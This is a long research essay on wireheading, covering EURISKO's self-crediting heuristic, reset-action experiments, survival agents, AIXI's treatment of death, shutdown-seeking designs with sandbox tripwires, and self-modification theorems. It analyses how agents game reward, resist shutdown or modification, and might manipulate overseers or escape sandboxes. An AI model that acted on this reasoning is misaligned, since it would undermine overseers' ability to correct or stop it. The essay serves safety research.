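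Small choices in the algorithm can hide the loss. A learner that uses reward centering and has estimated the average reward as 1 gets a centered reward of 0 at every step. If it also values the end of a run at 0, as ordinary algorithms do, ending and continuing are both worth 0. De Asis and colleagues correct this by setting the value of the end to −b/(1 − γ), where b is the estimated average. Here that is −10, so an action that ends the run is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and continuing is worth 0, which restores the gap of 9.

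A reward function that returns the same number for every input does not specify what happens when the inputs stop. If an agent treats its own destruction as the end of its reward, a high constant reward leaves it only its own survival to plan for.

### Is the constant state an attractor?

The participant who spoke of a "self-destructive bliss-out attractor" borrowed the term "attractor" from the study of dynamical systems, where it means a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from nearby and returns to after a small disturbance. The first part of the definition, approaching from nearby, fits a pure reinforcement learner that knows about the shortcut, because it has a reason to take the shortcut while the reward still varies.

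The second part applies to a value learner's estimates but not to the agent's behavior. If something lowers one estimate from 10 to 9, the next prediction error is 1 + 9 − 9 = 1, which pushes the estimate back up. But if a planner rates turning left and turning right equally, and chance switches it from left to right, nothing switches it back. An entropy bonus does push behavior, but towards random action.

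The agent may leave the constant state by chance. Suppose one of its seven possible actions would restore the original reward function. An agent that breaks ties at random will take this action after seven steps on average, and will then have the same reason to tamper as before, so it would go in and out of the constant state indefinitely. If restoring the function takes a long, exact sequence of steps, random action will almost never produce it, and the agent will stay in the constant state. "Trap" describes this second case better than "attractor", since the agent would not resist a maintainer who restored the function.

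That last point assumes that the agent does not foresee the repair. If it predicts that the maintainer's visit will lower its future reward, its options no longer have equal value, and it has the same incentive as the robot guarding its tape.

### What happened in EURISKO

The slogan's author cited EURISKO as a program that had this problem until its maintainer protected the reward function. Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, published an account in 1983 that differs from this retelling in several ways.

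EURISKO was a discovery program that invented concepts in areas such as mathematics, circuit design and a naval war game, as well as heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding more concepts. It stored each concept and heuristic as a record with named slots. One slot held the item's Worth, a number from 0 to 1000 that reflected how useful the item had been. Other things being equal, the program favored heuristics with higher Worth. Another slot named the item's creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the creator slots all held Lenat's name at first, and more and more of them held the names of heuristics as the program ran.

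One of the first heuristics that the program produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* that he and his colleagues could not see what was so good about it until they watched it run. Whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers", and so collected credit for other heuristics' work. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not change.

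The retelling is right about the protected code. But EURISKO was not a reinforcement learner, and Worth was a rating of its parts, not a reward signal for the whole program. H59 raised its own rating above the others, which distorted the ranking but did not make the ratings constant. The program would have lost its basis for choosing if every heuristic had reached 999, but Lenat describes only one that did something like that, and he does not say it stopped the program from working. The episode is good early evidence that a self-modifying program can corrupt its own scoring, but it does not support the idea that corrupted scoring ends planning.

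EURISKO damaged itself in other ways. During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", it came up with the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics are bad and should be removed. This heuristic happened to be among the first the program deleted, which solved the problem. In another run, on Lisp programming, EURISKO discovered the concept of an atom, a basic data type in that language, and could then wreck its own environment by overwriting part of the atoms' data. Lenat also reports that letting the program rewrite its control code always produced bugs. Poor programming caused these failures, and none of them involved a high score.

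### A bounded reward that the agent could reset

Metoyer's experiments come closer to the case in the slogan, because the agents could take an action that made part of their own reward constant. Agents with that action rarely learned to solve either game. The details suggest that something other than constant reward explains their near-random behavior, although constant reward should produce similar behavior.

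The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp an object and to open a door. Each starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to 1. A view that the agent has not seen before in the episode lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door clears the corresponding need. Metoyer squares the three needs and adds them to get the agent's drive D, which begins at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent receives a satiation reward equal to the fall in drive:

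reward = D(before) − D(after).

If the drive rises, the reward is negative. The reset action gives a reward equal to the entire current drive. The agent also receives a reward of up to 1 for solving the game, which shrinks the longer it takes. In the first game, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps, and a typical shortest solution of 17 steps gives a reward of about 0.98.

Over an episode, the satiation reward adds up to (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + …, where the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer proves that this cap also holds with discounting. The reset doesn't get around the cap because it is only another way to bring the drive to zero.

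An agent that never solves the game can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total. The best solving route Metoyer found earned at least 1.46 on every layout he checked, at every growth rate he used to train agents with the reset. In all these cases, maximizing total reward required solving the game, so whatever went wrong in training was not optimal under the objective.

| Game | Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalized | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
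|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the reset available, the DoorKey agents usually got as far as the key, which they collected in 73–92% of episodes. They opened the door much less often, in 14–17%, and their episodes ran almost to the time limit. Metoyer measured the randomness of their choices by entropy, which can be at most 1.946 for seven actions. Across the four DoorKey settings, median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

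The trained agents pressed the reset only some of the time, on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 27% or 19% when needs grew fast. A fully random agent would press it on 14% of steps. Metoyer concludes that the learner failed to learn the task, stayed diffuse, and pressed the reset more often when its needs grew faster.

An entropy bonus should produce near-random behavior under a constant reward, and Metoyer's learner, PPO, had a small one. But the reward here was not constant, since reaching the goal earned nearly a full point. In the DoorKey runs with the reset, 79 of 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had partly learned to solve the game before getting worse. This counts against the picture of a capable agent that discovers bliss and gives up its work,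 since most of these agents never became capable.

Metoyer suggests an explanation that he has not tested. Near-random behavior with an occasional reset already keeps the needs low. The trained agents collected 93–96% of the cap this way, so they had little left to learn from the satiation reward except when to press. Each press is also rewarded immediately, while a near-random agent rarely reaches the goal. When PPO normalizes its advantages, the frequent small rewards may set the scale and outweigh the rare large one. The effect of normalization is hard to check, because without it PPO failed DoorKey in all 20 runs even when trained on the task reward alone.

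With normalization on, the task reward alone was enough in 11 of 20 runs. Adding a satiation reward that the agent could not reset raised this to 20 of 20 at the slower growth rate. Letting the agent reset that reward lowered the count to 1 of 20, fewer than with the task reward alone.

A price on the reset brought the task back.

| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent on reset | Median episode length |
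|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified version of the game, the best policy gives up the reset once the penalty for using it exceeds about 0.011. The agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, which is consistent with that threshold but too wide a range to pin it down. He had expected a penalty of 0.1 to be too low and had predicted 3 solved runs, but there were 20.

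PPO could also fail without any reset. At faster growth rates, some DoorKey agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, which relieved one need while the other two rose towards their maximum. With normalization on, none did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At 1/20, the fastest rate Metoyer used in training, the agents that did this averaged a total return of about −0.94, and none beat the best route that solved the task on any layout. In KeyCorridor, the habit appeared early in training and then almost disappeared.

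How far the collapse generalizes is an open question. Metoyer tested one learner on two small grid games. He varied its normalization and lowered its discount factor in one run, but kept its other settings fixed. He did not vary the size of the entropy bonus, which is probably the most important omission given how close the agents came to acting at random. The calculations showing that solving the games was optimal came after the experiments and assume an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. The reset was also available at every step from the start of training, and an agent that learned its task before finding the reset might have kept what it had learned.

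## Whether the agent protects itself or accepts destruction

An agent with constant reward may still have one reason to plan, which is to keep the reward coming. Whether it does so depends on the value it assigns to its own destruction. Writers on wireheading have made opposite predictions about this, often without stating what value they assume.

### The case for an inert agent

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach predicted in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that a superintelligent AI will never "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents it as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. On this view, the AI would foresee how much work that would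 take and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips.

The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that an AI that could kill everyone to make more paperclips would have easier ways to get reward. It could bribe someone to change its source code, copy itself with an easier reward function, or fire gamma rays at its own memory until the counter there reached its maximum. If the LessWrong commenters are also right that an agent with maximum reward has nothing left to plan for, any agent clever enough to be dangerous would disable itself first.

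Bach's remark holds only for tasks that are alternatives to hacking the reward function. An agent that can easily hack its reward function doesn't need to conquer the world to get high reward, but it may still have reason to guard the hack, because it can do both. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step is worth about 6.5 if it drops to 0 after ten steps and 10 if it lasts forever. A defence that makes the reward permanent is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the agent's discounted reward by less than about 3.5. The agent wouldn't skip this defence out of laziness, since effort matters to a pure reinforcement learner only if it reduces or delays the reward. Bach's remark therefore supports inertness only if the hack also ends the agent's interest in later rewards.

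### The case for a guarded reward

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues for the opposite prediction. A chess robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. For similar reasons, it will try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources. It doesn't need to value survival for its own sake to do any of this. Omohundro also considers a robot whose goal is to maximize the register that counts its wins. This robot would stop playing and increment the register instead. A robot that valued actual wins would have no reason to change the register, so the Lebowski theorem doesn't apply to it or to an AI that values actual paperclips.

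Omohundro doesn't discuss the register robot further, but his point about the off switch also applies to it, since an unplugged robot can't increment its register. Once the register is full, whether the robot protects itself depends on its exact goal. If its goal depends only on the number stored there, it needs to protect the register but can let the rest of itself be destroyed. A pure reinforcement learner adds a new reward to its total at every step, so it also needs the steps to continue.

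Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a reason why even a modest goal might lead an AI to take endless precautions. An AI that has to make only ten paperclips can always check once more that there are ten, and it values a little more certainty above stopping (*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary). Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this entrenchment and trace it to three assumptions: the agent maximizes expected utility, it never assigns zero probability to something that could happen, and it gains utility only if it at least reaches its goal.

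A wireheaded agent would have a similar incentive. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that someone permanently cuts the wire. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth 9.17. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises this to 9.91, and reducing it to 0.01% raises it to 9.99. The gains shrink quickly, but the agent has no better use for its time. How much effort it would put into them depends on its patience. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add an argument based on the agent's uncertainty about what its reward depends on.

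This incentive doesn't have to lead to violence. If an attack might provoke people into cutting the wire, hiding or bargaining would be safer. *Superintelligence 12* also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that stories of AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence brings ambition, but the argument for guarding assumes only that the agent expects more reward with a guard than without one. Still, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind shutdown resistance need more defence before they can support concerns about existential risk. For a wireheaded agent, the assumption that most needs defending is that it would count its destruction as a loss.

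### Ring and Orseau's survival agent

The agents in the delusion-box argument could not die. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in the second half of their paper by placing the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever program is stored there. At each step the agent outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action, and the program it proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run.

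They define a survival agent as one that gets a utility of 1 at every step at which its program is the original one, and 0 otherwise. It gives equal weight to a fixed number of coming steps. They then argue that a reinforcement learner with a delusion box acts exactly like this survival agent, under four special conditions:

1. The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action.
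2. The simpleton makes the box output 0, so the reward is zero after the modification.
3. The observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, next to the reward that the box has set.
4. The agent knows its environment from the start and doesn't have to learn it.

While its original program runs, an optimal agent sets the box to return 1, so it receives a reward of 1 whenever that program is intact. A reward of 1 also implies an intact program, because the simpleton receives 0. The reinforcement learner and the survival agent therefore get the same utility at every step. Since they also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

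The agent resists modification mainly because the reward afterward would be zero. It judges the future by its present standard, and it counts the rewards that arrive after something has replaced its program. If the simpleton left the box at 1, the agent would expect the same reward with or without the replacement and would have no reason to resist it. The agent therefore protects its program only to keep the reward coming.

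In the LessWrong account, the agent rewrites itself so that it values every input equally. Ring and Orseau's agent can't do this because it has only two programs to choose from, and neither has that effect. Their result covers an agent that controls its reward signal but can still plan, so it doesn't contradict the prediction that a more thorough rewrite would leave the agent inert. It does count against the idea that controlling the reward signal is enough to make an agent harmless.

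The reinforcement learning agent can also see threats coming, because it fakes only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box blinds them to threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, then use the box for as long as it needs. The knowledge-seeker would also protect its program, but it is not simply a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't by itself bring it any knowledge.

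An agent that has to learn its environment may be worse at surviving than one that already knows it. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the survival agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or even became the only way to avoid some greater danger, the agent would not find out. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version of the reinforcement learner to approach the survival agent's behavior in the limit, but they don't prove it.

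Some trained agents do avoid death, but for another reason. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites a study of curiosity-driven agents that learned not to die in video games. Dying only sent them back to the start, but the start had become too familiar to earn much reward. Their reward depended on seeing new things, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that gets the same reward whatever it sees.

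### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau stipulate that modification brings zero reward. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which an agent receives no more inputs and takes no more actions. They show that AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer, already assigns death a reward of zero by its definition.

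Ordinarily, a model of the environment gives probabilities to the possible next inputs that add up to 1. AIXI's models may fall short of 1, because some of the programs it considers stop without producing another input, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance. Mathematicians call an assignment of this kind a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

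L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next inputs).

Suppose a model predicts that, after some action, an input with reward 1 has probability 0.5 and an input with reward 0 has probability 0.3. Then L, the remaining probability, is 0.2. If no input arrives, the agent never acts again, because it is defined to choose an action only after an input.

A more familiar model of death is a state that the agent can't leave, where it receives the same input forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for a reward maximizer if the reward in that state is 0. To convert one into the other, they assign the missing 0.2 to a death input that has reward 0 and repeats forever. This doesn't change the value of any policy, because each new term in the sum is a probability multiplied by 0. AIXI therefore treats death as receiving reward 0 forever, even though nobody specified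 that reward, and it can plan around death without an explicit concept of it.

Suppose an agent of AIXI's type has rewritten its reward function to return the maximum reward for every input. If the agent were destroyed, it would receive no more inputs and the function would no longer run, so the agent counts the missing rewards as 0 when it plans. It would therefore prefer to survive if the maximum is positive, provided that the rewrite left its planning and predictions intact.

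### How the sign of the reward changes the choice

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that already knows its true environment. In both, they assume that at least one action has a nonzero value.

- If no reward is ever negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. Death is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- If all rewards are negative and a certainly fatal action is available, the agent will take one. Every way of staying alive is worth less than 0.

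Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the agent's choices, as it can in De Asis and colleagues' episodic problems, because the value of death stays at 0. Designers can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

For an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns 0.6 per step, staying alive is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and death is worth 0, so it stays alive. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward and changes nothing else, the agent earns −0.4 per step and staying alive is worth −4, so death is better. The comparison is different for an agent that can wirehead, which here means immediately and permanently raising its reward to the top of the scale.

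| Subtracted from every reward | Value of working | Value of wireheading | Value of death | Best choice without a shortcut | Best choice with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Work | Wirehead |
| 0.8 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Die | Wirehead |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | 0 | Die | Wirehead or die |
| 1.2 | −6 | −2 | 0 | Die | Die |

After a subtraction of 0.8, the shortcut gives the agent a reason to live, which its work does not. After a subtraction of 1, rewards run from −1 to 0, and an agent that holds its reward at the maximum would neither resist destruction nor seek it. Martin and colleagues leave out situations where every action is worth 0, on the grounds that the agent then has no interesting decision to make. But a wireheaded agent on this scale is in that situation, and it is the closest their model comes to the inert agent of the LessWrong argument. If the agent had to spend two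 steps at −1 before the shortcut worked, the shortcut would be worth −1.9, and an agent with a quick way to die would take it instead.

The theorem about self-preservation applies only when death is certain, and an agent with positive rewards may still take risks. Suppose the agent that earns 0.6 per step can earn 1 for a single step by doing something that kills it with probability p, in which case it gets no reward for that step or afterward. The gamble is worth (1 − p)(1 + 0.9 × 6), or 6.4(1 − p), so the agent should accept it if p is below 6.25%. When rewards are positive, wireheading makes an agent more cautious, because an agent that already receives the maximum of 1 gains nothing from gambling and should refuse even the smallest risk of death.

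### What AIXI comes to believe about its own survival

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so its caution also depends on how likely it thinks death is. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of this risk goes to zero if the environment is safe, but also if it is dangerous.

To see why, suppose a risky environment gives each of two inputs a probability of 0.45 at every step and leaves 0.1 for death. Its safe twin divides the input probabilities by 0.9, so each becomes 0.5. If an agent starts out thinking the two environments equally likely, each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky one by 0.9, and after 22 steps they are about 1 to 10. Only the agent's own death would count in favor of the risky environment, and an agent can't learn from that, so the odds never rise, and they fall whenever it survives a real risk.

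This shift in the odds holds for any Bayesian mixture that contains both environments. The stronger result, that the estimated risk of death falls to zero, depends on AIXI's prior, which favors simple programs, and on the true environment being computable. It also applies only to agents that survive long enough. At a risk of 10% per step, about one agent in 38,000 survives 100 steps.

The agent's estimated risk of death goes to zero only for the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the belief that jumping would kill it. In their summary, AIXI learns that it will live forever but not necessarily that it is immortal. An agent that has avoided all danger can therefore remain careful, while one that has survived many attempts on its life may stop defending itself. The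 second agent would still aim to protect its reward but would no longer recognize the threat.

Martin and colleagues caution that their agents are uncomputable and that real ones may behave differently. But their results explain why it can look right to predict either that an agent will protect itself or that it will accept destruction. With the same intelligence and the same control over its reward, an agent can protect itself, ignore its own destruction or seek it, depending on where the designer set zero on the reward scale.

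### Using self-destruction as a safety device

Leaving an easy shortcut in reach as a trap for any agent that became too capable would rely on wireheading making the agent harmless. The main objection is the survival-agent result, because on a positive reward scale an agent in the trap has good reason to keep people away from the shortcut.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards instead, so that the agent prefers death. It would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Nobody would have to specify or enforce a shutdown condition. They concede that such an agent is itself a safety risk, because it may choose a destructive way to die, and that giving it a safe way to die is a significant design problem. Wireheading adds another difficulty, because an agent that can set its reward signal above zero has a reason to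 stay alive.

It would also be hard to get any work out of such an agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent that shuts itself down at the first chance fairly safe but not very useful. To solve this, Goldstein and Robinson propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, in an environment that prevents shutdown until the AI has either done enough useful work or developed a dangerous ability. To guard against hacking, for example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. The AI would then have to work for access unless it could break the code, in which case it would use that skill to shut itself down.

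They claim three benefits. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and designers could reward it in training. An AI that has shut down can't keep taking precautions, so entrenchment is less of a danger. Each obstacle also serves as a tripwire, because the AI's shutdown reveals that it has gained the ability to overcome that obstacle.

The main objection, which Goldstein and Robinson take from Soares and colleagues (2015), is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by threatening them or doing its work as annoyingly as possible. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is relatively safe, since the AI ends up switched off and the designers can try again. They also propose shutting down a misbehaving AI slowly, so that it first loses the computing power it needs to keep manipulating anyone. The reply is plausible for mild misbehavior but less convincing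 if the first threat does serious harm. They also accept that good obstacles might be impossible to design for a superintelligent AI.

A more basic problem is that a pure reinforcement learner may prefer staying on to pressing the shutdown button if it can set its own reward. Suppose that pressing the button gives a reward of 20 once and then ends all reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 0.6 per step should press it, since staying on is worth only 6. But if the agent can set its reward to 20 at every step, staying on is worth 200. Goldstein and Robinson recognize a version of this problem, in which the AI learns to value the button and disables it so that pressing it no longer shuts the AI down. They suggest negative rewards as a possible remedy, but this too works only if the agent can't raise its reward above zero.

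*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way an agent with the goal of shutting down could fail to do so. Such an agent will value steps that bring shutdown closer. If that value is mistaken for reward during training, the agent may stay on indefinitely to keep being rewarded for those steps.

Conitzer develops the proposal further by making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI sits inside a deliberately weak sandbox, which is inside a much stronger one, with the shutdown button between them. Any dangerous ability should give the AI a quick way out of the weak sandbox. For instance, the designers could set up a public website that opens the weak sandbox after a single visit, so an AI that gained free access to the internet could shut down at once.

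Conitzer also sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme, but it needs four strong assumptions. Every dangerous set of abilities must have a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI at that intermediate level before they build a dangerous one. That AI must press the button immediately. People must then stop building stronger AIs, although they might prefer to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on. Even an AI that stays on and works well could cause trouble if people came to depend on it before it found a way to shut itself down.

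## How a model of itself changes what the agent does

An agent protects itself only from events that it expects to reduce its reward. Ring and Orseau's survival agent was built to expect that losing its program would end its reward. Other agents would have to work this out, which requires some kind of self-model, and AIXI lacks one.

### The anvil problem

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. AIXI likewise adapts its actions to what it observes, but assumes that no event will overwrite the policy it uses to choose them.

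The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded from this that AIXI and its computable approximation AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". *Anvil Problem*, which quotes him, attributes this behavior to the way AIXI plans. To value an action, AIXI works out the best action at the next step, then the best one after that, and so on to its time horizon. The calculation does not account for the possibility that the machine making those later choices will no longer work properly.

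The claim is too strong if taken literally. Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI can assign some probability to its inputs stopping, and that it values whatever follows at 0, so it could avoid an anvil for the same reason it avoids a cliff. But it would have to expect the anvil to be fatal before one had ever fallen on it, because it can't learn from an experience that destroys it.

An agent handles damage that leaves it running less well than it handles death. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.6 per step. An experiment gives a single reward of 1 but damages the agent's processor, so that it then acts at random and receives 0.1 per step. The experiment is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and declining it is worth 6. An agent that assumes it will always choose well values the experiment at 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and goes ahead. Because its inputs never stop, the damage doesn't show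 up as the missing probability that represents death.

A trainer might be able to teach the agent caution through rewards. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's suggestion that a human watch the agent and press one button to reward good decisions and another to punish bad ones. Punishing the agent after the anvil has landed would be too late, but the trainer can lower the reward as soon as the agent starts to lift it. This would probably teach the agent that lifting anvils is bad, but not that its choices depend on the machine it runs on, so it would have no particular reason to avoid a furnace.

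The right prior beliefs could also make the agent cautious, but with a similar weakness. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI strongly believe that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent will then avoid anvils if the policy does, but may drop one if the policy includes that.

### What partial damage can teach

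The usual reply to the anvil problem is that the agent could learn about its own fragility from milder accidents. A person who believes in an immaterial soul can still notice that a blow to the head impairs their thinking. Whether AIXI could discover something similar depends on what it counts as its own past actions.

Suppose engineers disturb the agent's processor for an hour, so that its arm moves left whenever it would have chosen right. If the agent takes its record of actions at face value, it treats the leftward moves as its own choices. They look like mistakes, and it expects to choose well again from the next step on. The moves give it no evidence about whether its environment can harm it.

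The agent could instead ignore that record and recompute what it would have chosen at each past step. It would find that it chose to move its arm right while its camera showed the arm going left, and that this happened only when engineers were touching a certain box. A simple explanation is that touching the box breaks the link between choice and movement. If a screwdriver in the box can break the link for an hour, an anvil on the box might break it permanently, leaving the agent unable to steer its body towards reward. The agent would therefore avoid the anvil without representing that the box computes its choices.

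This reply requires somebody to inflict the mild damage safely, and it requires the agent to generalize from mild damage to total damage, which it cannot test. A real agent would also have only approximated its best action in the past, with whatever computing time it had. If it recomputes with more time and gets a different answer, it could mistake its own earlier errors for interference. Such an agent could plausibly learn caution with help early in its training, but this is not guaranteed.

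### AIXI as part of its environment

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world. Ordinary AIXI has hypotheses about how its percepts, each an observation and a reward, follow from its actions. Their variant, joint AIXI, has hypotheses about the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as though a single program produced both. It still chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but it treats each action it considers as evidence about which program is running.

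Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely so far, and one gives a certain next action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. When joint AIXI considers that action, it weighs their forecasts 9 to 1. Ordinary AIXI would weigh them equally, because it doesn't treat its own choice as a clue about the world. In general, joint AIXI gives hypothesis i the weight

wᵢ × νᵢ(history and action) / ξ(history and action),

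where wᵢ is the hypothesis's prior weight, νᵢ is the probability it assigns, and ξ is the probability under the whole mixture. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what the action would be a sign of.

Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this simple approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove one failure, in an environment where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls toward zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives it stays above a fixed positive level. But these sequences are uncomputable, and an adversary chooses them in the proof. Joint AIXI's own policy may never produce one, so it is unknown whether the failure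 would occur in practice.

They also prove that joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment of the kind it considers, whatever actions it takes, if it rescales its probabilities so that those of the possible next symbols always add up to 1. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem. But rescaling also removes the missing probability that stands for death, so the agent would need another way to represent it, such as an explicit death state.

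Other designs depart further from AIXI. Reflective AIXI gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same special oracle, so that the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent approach, but it assumes unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it plans only one step ahead. In the most extreme version of Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, from 2012, the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. This seems to capture every way events could alter the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

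An agent that predicts a change to itself still needs a standard for judging that change a loss, and none of these self-models provides one.

### Three ways to value a self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates the question of whether an agent predicts how a modification will change its later actions from the question of whether it scores the results by its present goal or by the goal it will have afterwards. In the paper's model, the agent takes an ordinary action at each step and picks its utility function for the next step. A utility function gives every history a score between 0 and 1. For a reinforcement learner, the score is the latest reward.

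Let uₜ be the utility function at step t and hₜ the history through that step. The three kinds of agent maximize the expected value of these sums:

- A hedonistic agent maximizes uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …, so it scores each step by the function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent maximizes uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …, and predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions.
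- A realistic agent maximizes the same sum as the ignorant one, but predicts the actions of whatever policy its modification installs.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move, it receives the state of the game and a reward. Because of a bug, the agent can send a command that changes its utility function to "return 1", which gives every history a score of 1. Suppose good play earns 0.6 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The agent can send the command together with an ordinary move, so it doesn't have to give up a move to send it.

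| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching to "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects the maximum score at every step. No policy can be worth more, so switching is optimal after any history. Everitt and colleagues prove this in their first theorem.

The ignorant agent scores the future by its present function and assumes that it will keep playing good chess, so the switch appears to make no difference. The agent may send the command by accident, and if it then plays carelessly, the result is worth only 1.5 by its original function. The second theorem generalizes this indifference. All self-modifications look equally good to an agent whose policies, beliefs and goals do not depend on the record of past modifications. The agent that accepted a damaging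 experiment in exchange for one high reward made a similar mistake.

The realistic agent foresees that it would play carelessly after changing its utility function. It expects the change to yield 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 at each later step, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it leaves the function alone. By the third theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs is also optimal under the original utility function. Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict improvement to do so. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, and their result holds however the agent breaks ties. But it covers only histories that occur, and it assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that nobody else changes its utility function.

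A self-model alone does not stop an agent from rewriting its goal. The definition of the hedonistic agent also assumes that the present policy continues, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their first theorem has an equivalent for hedonistic agents that predict their later actions correctly. Such an agent predicts that it will stop playing good chess, but this doesn't count against the switch because its future function will give careless play a score of 1.

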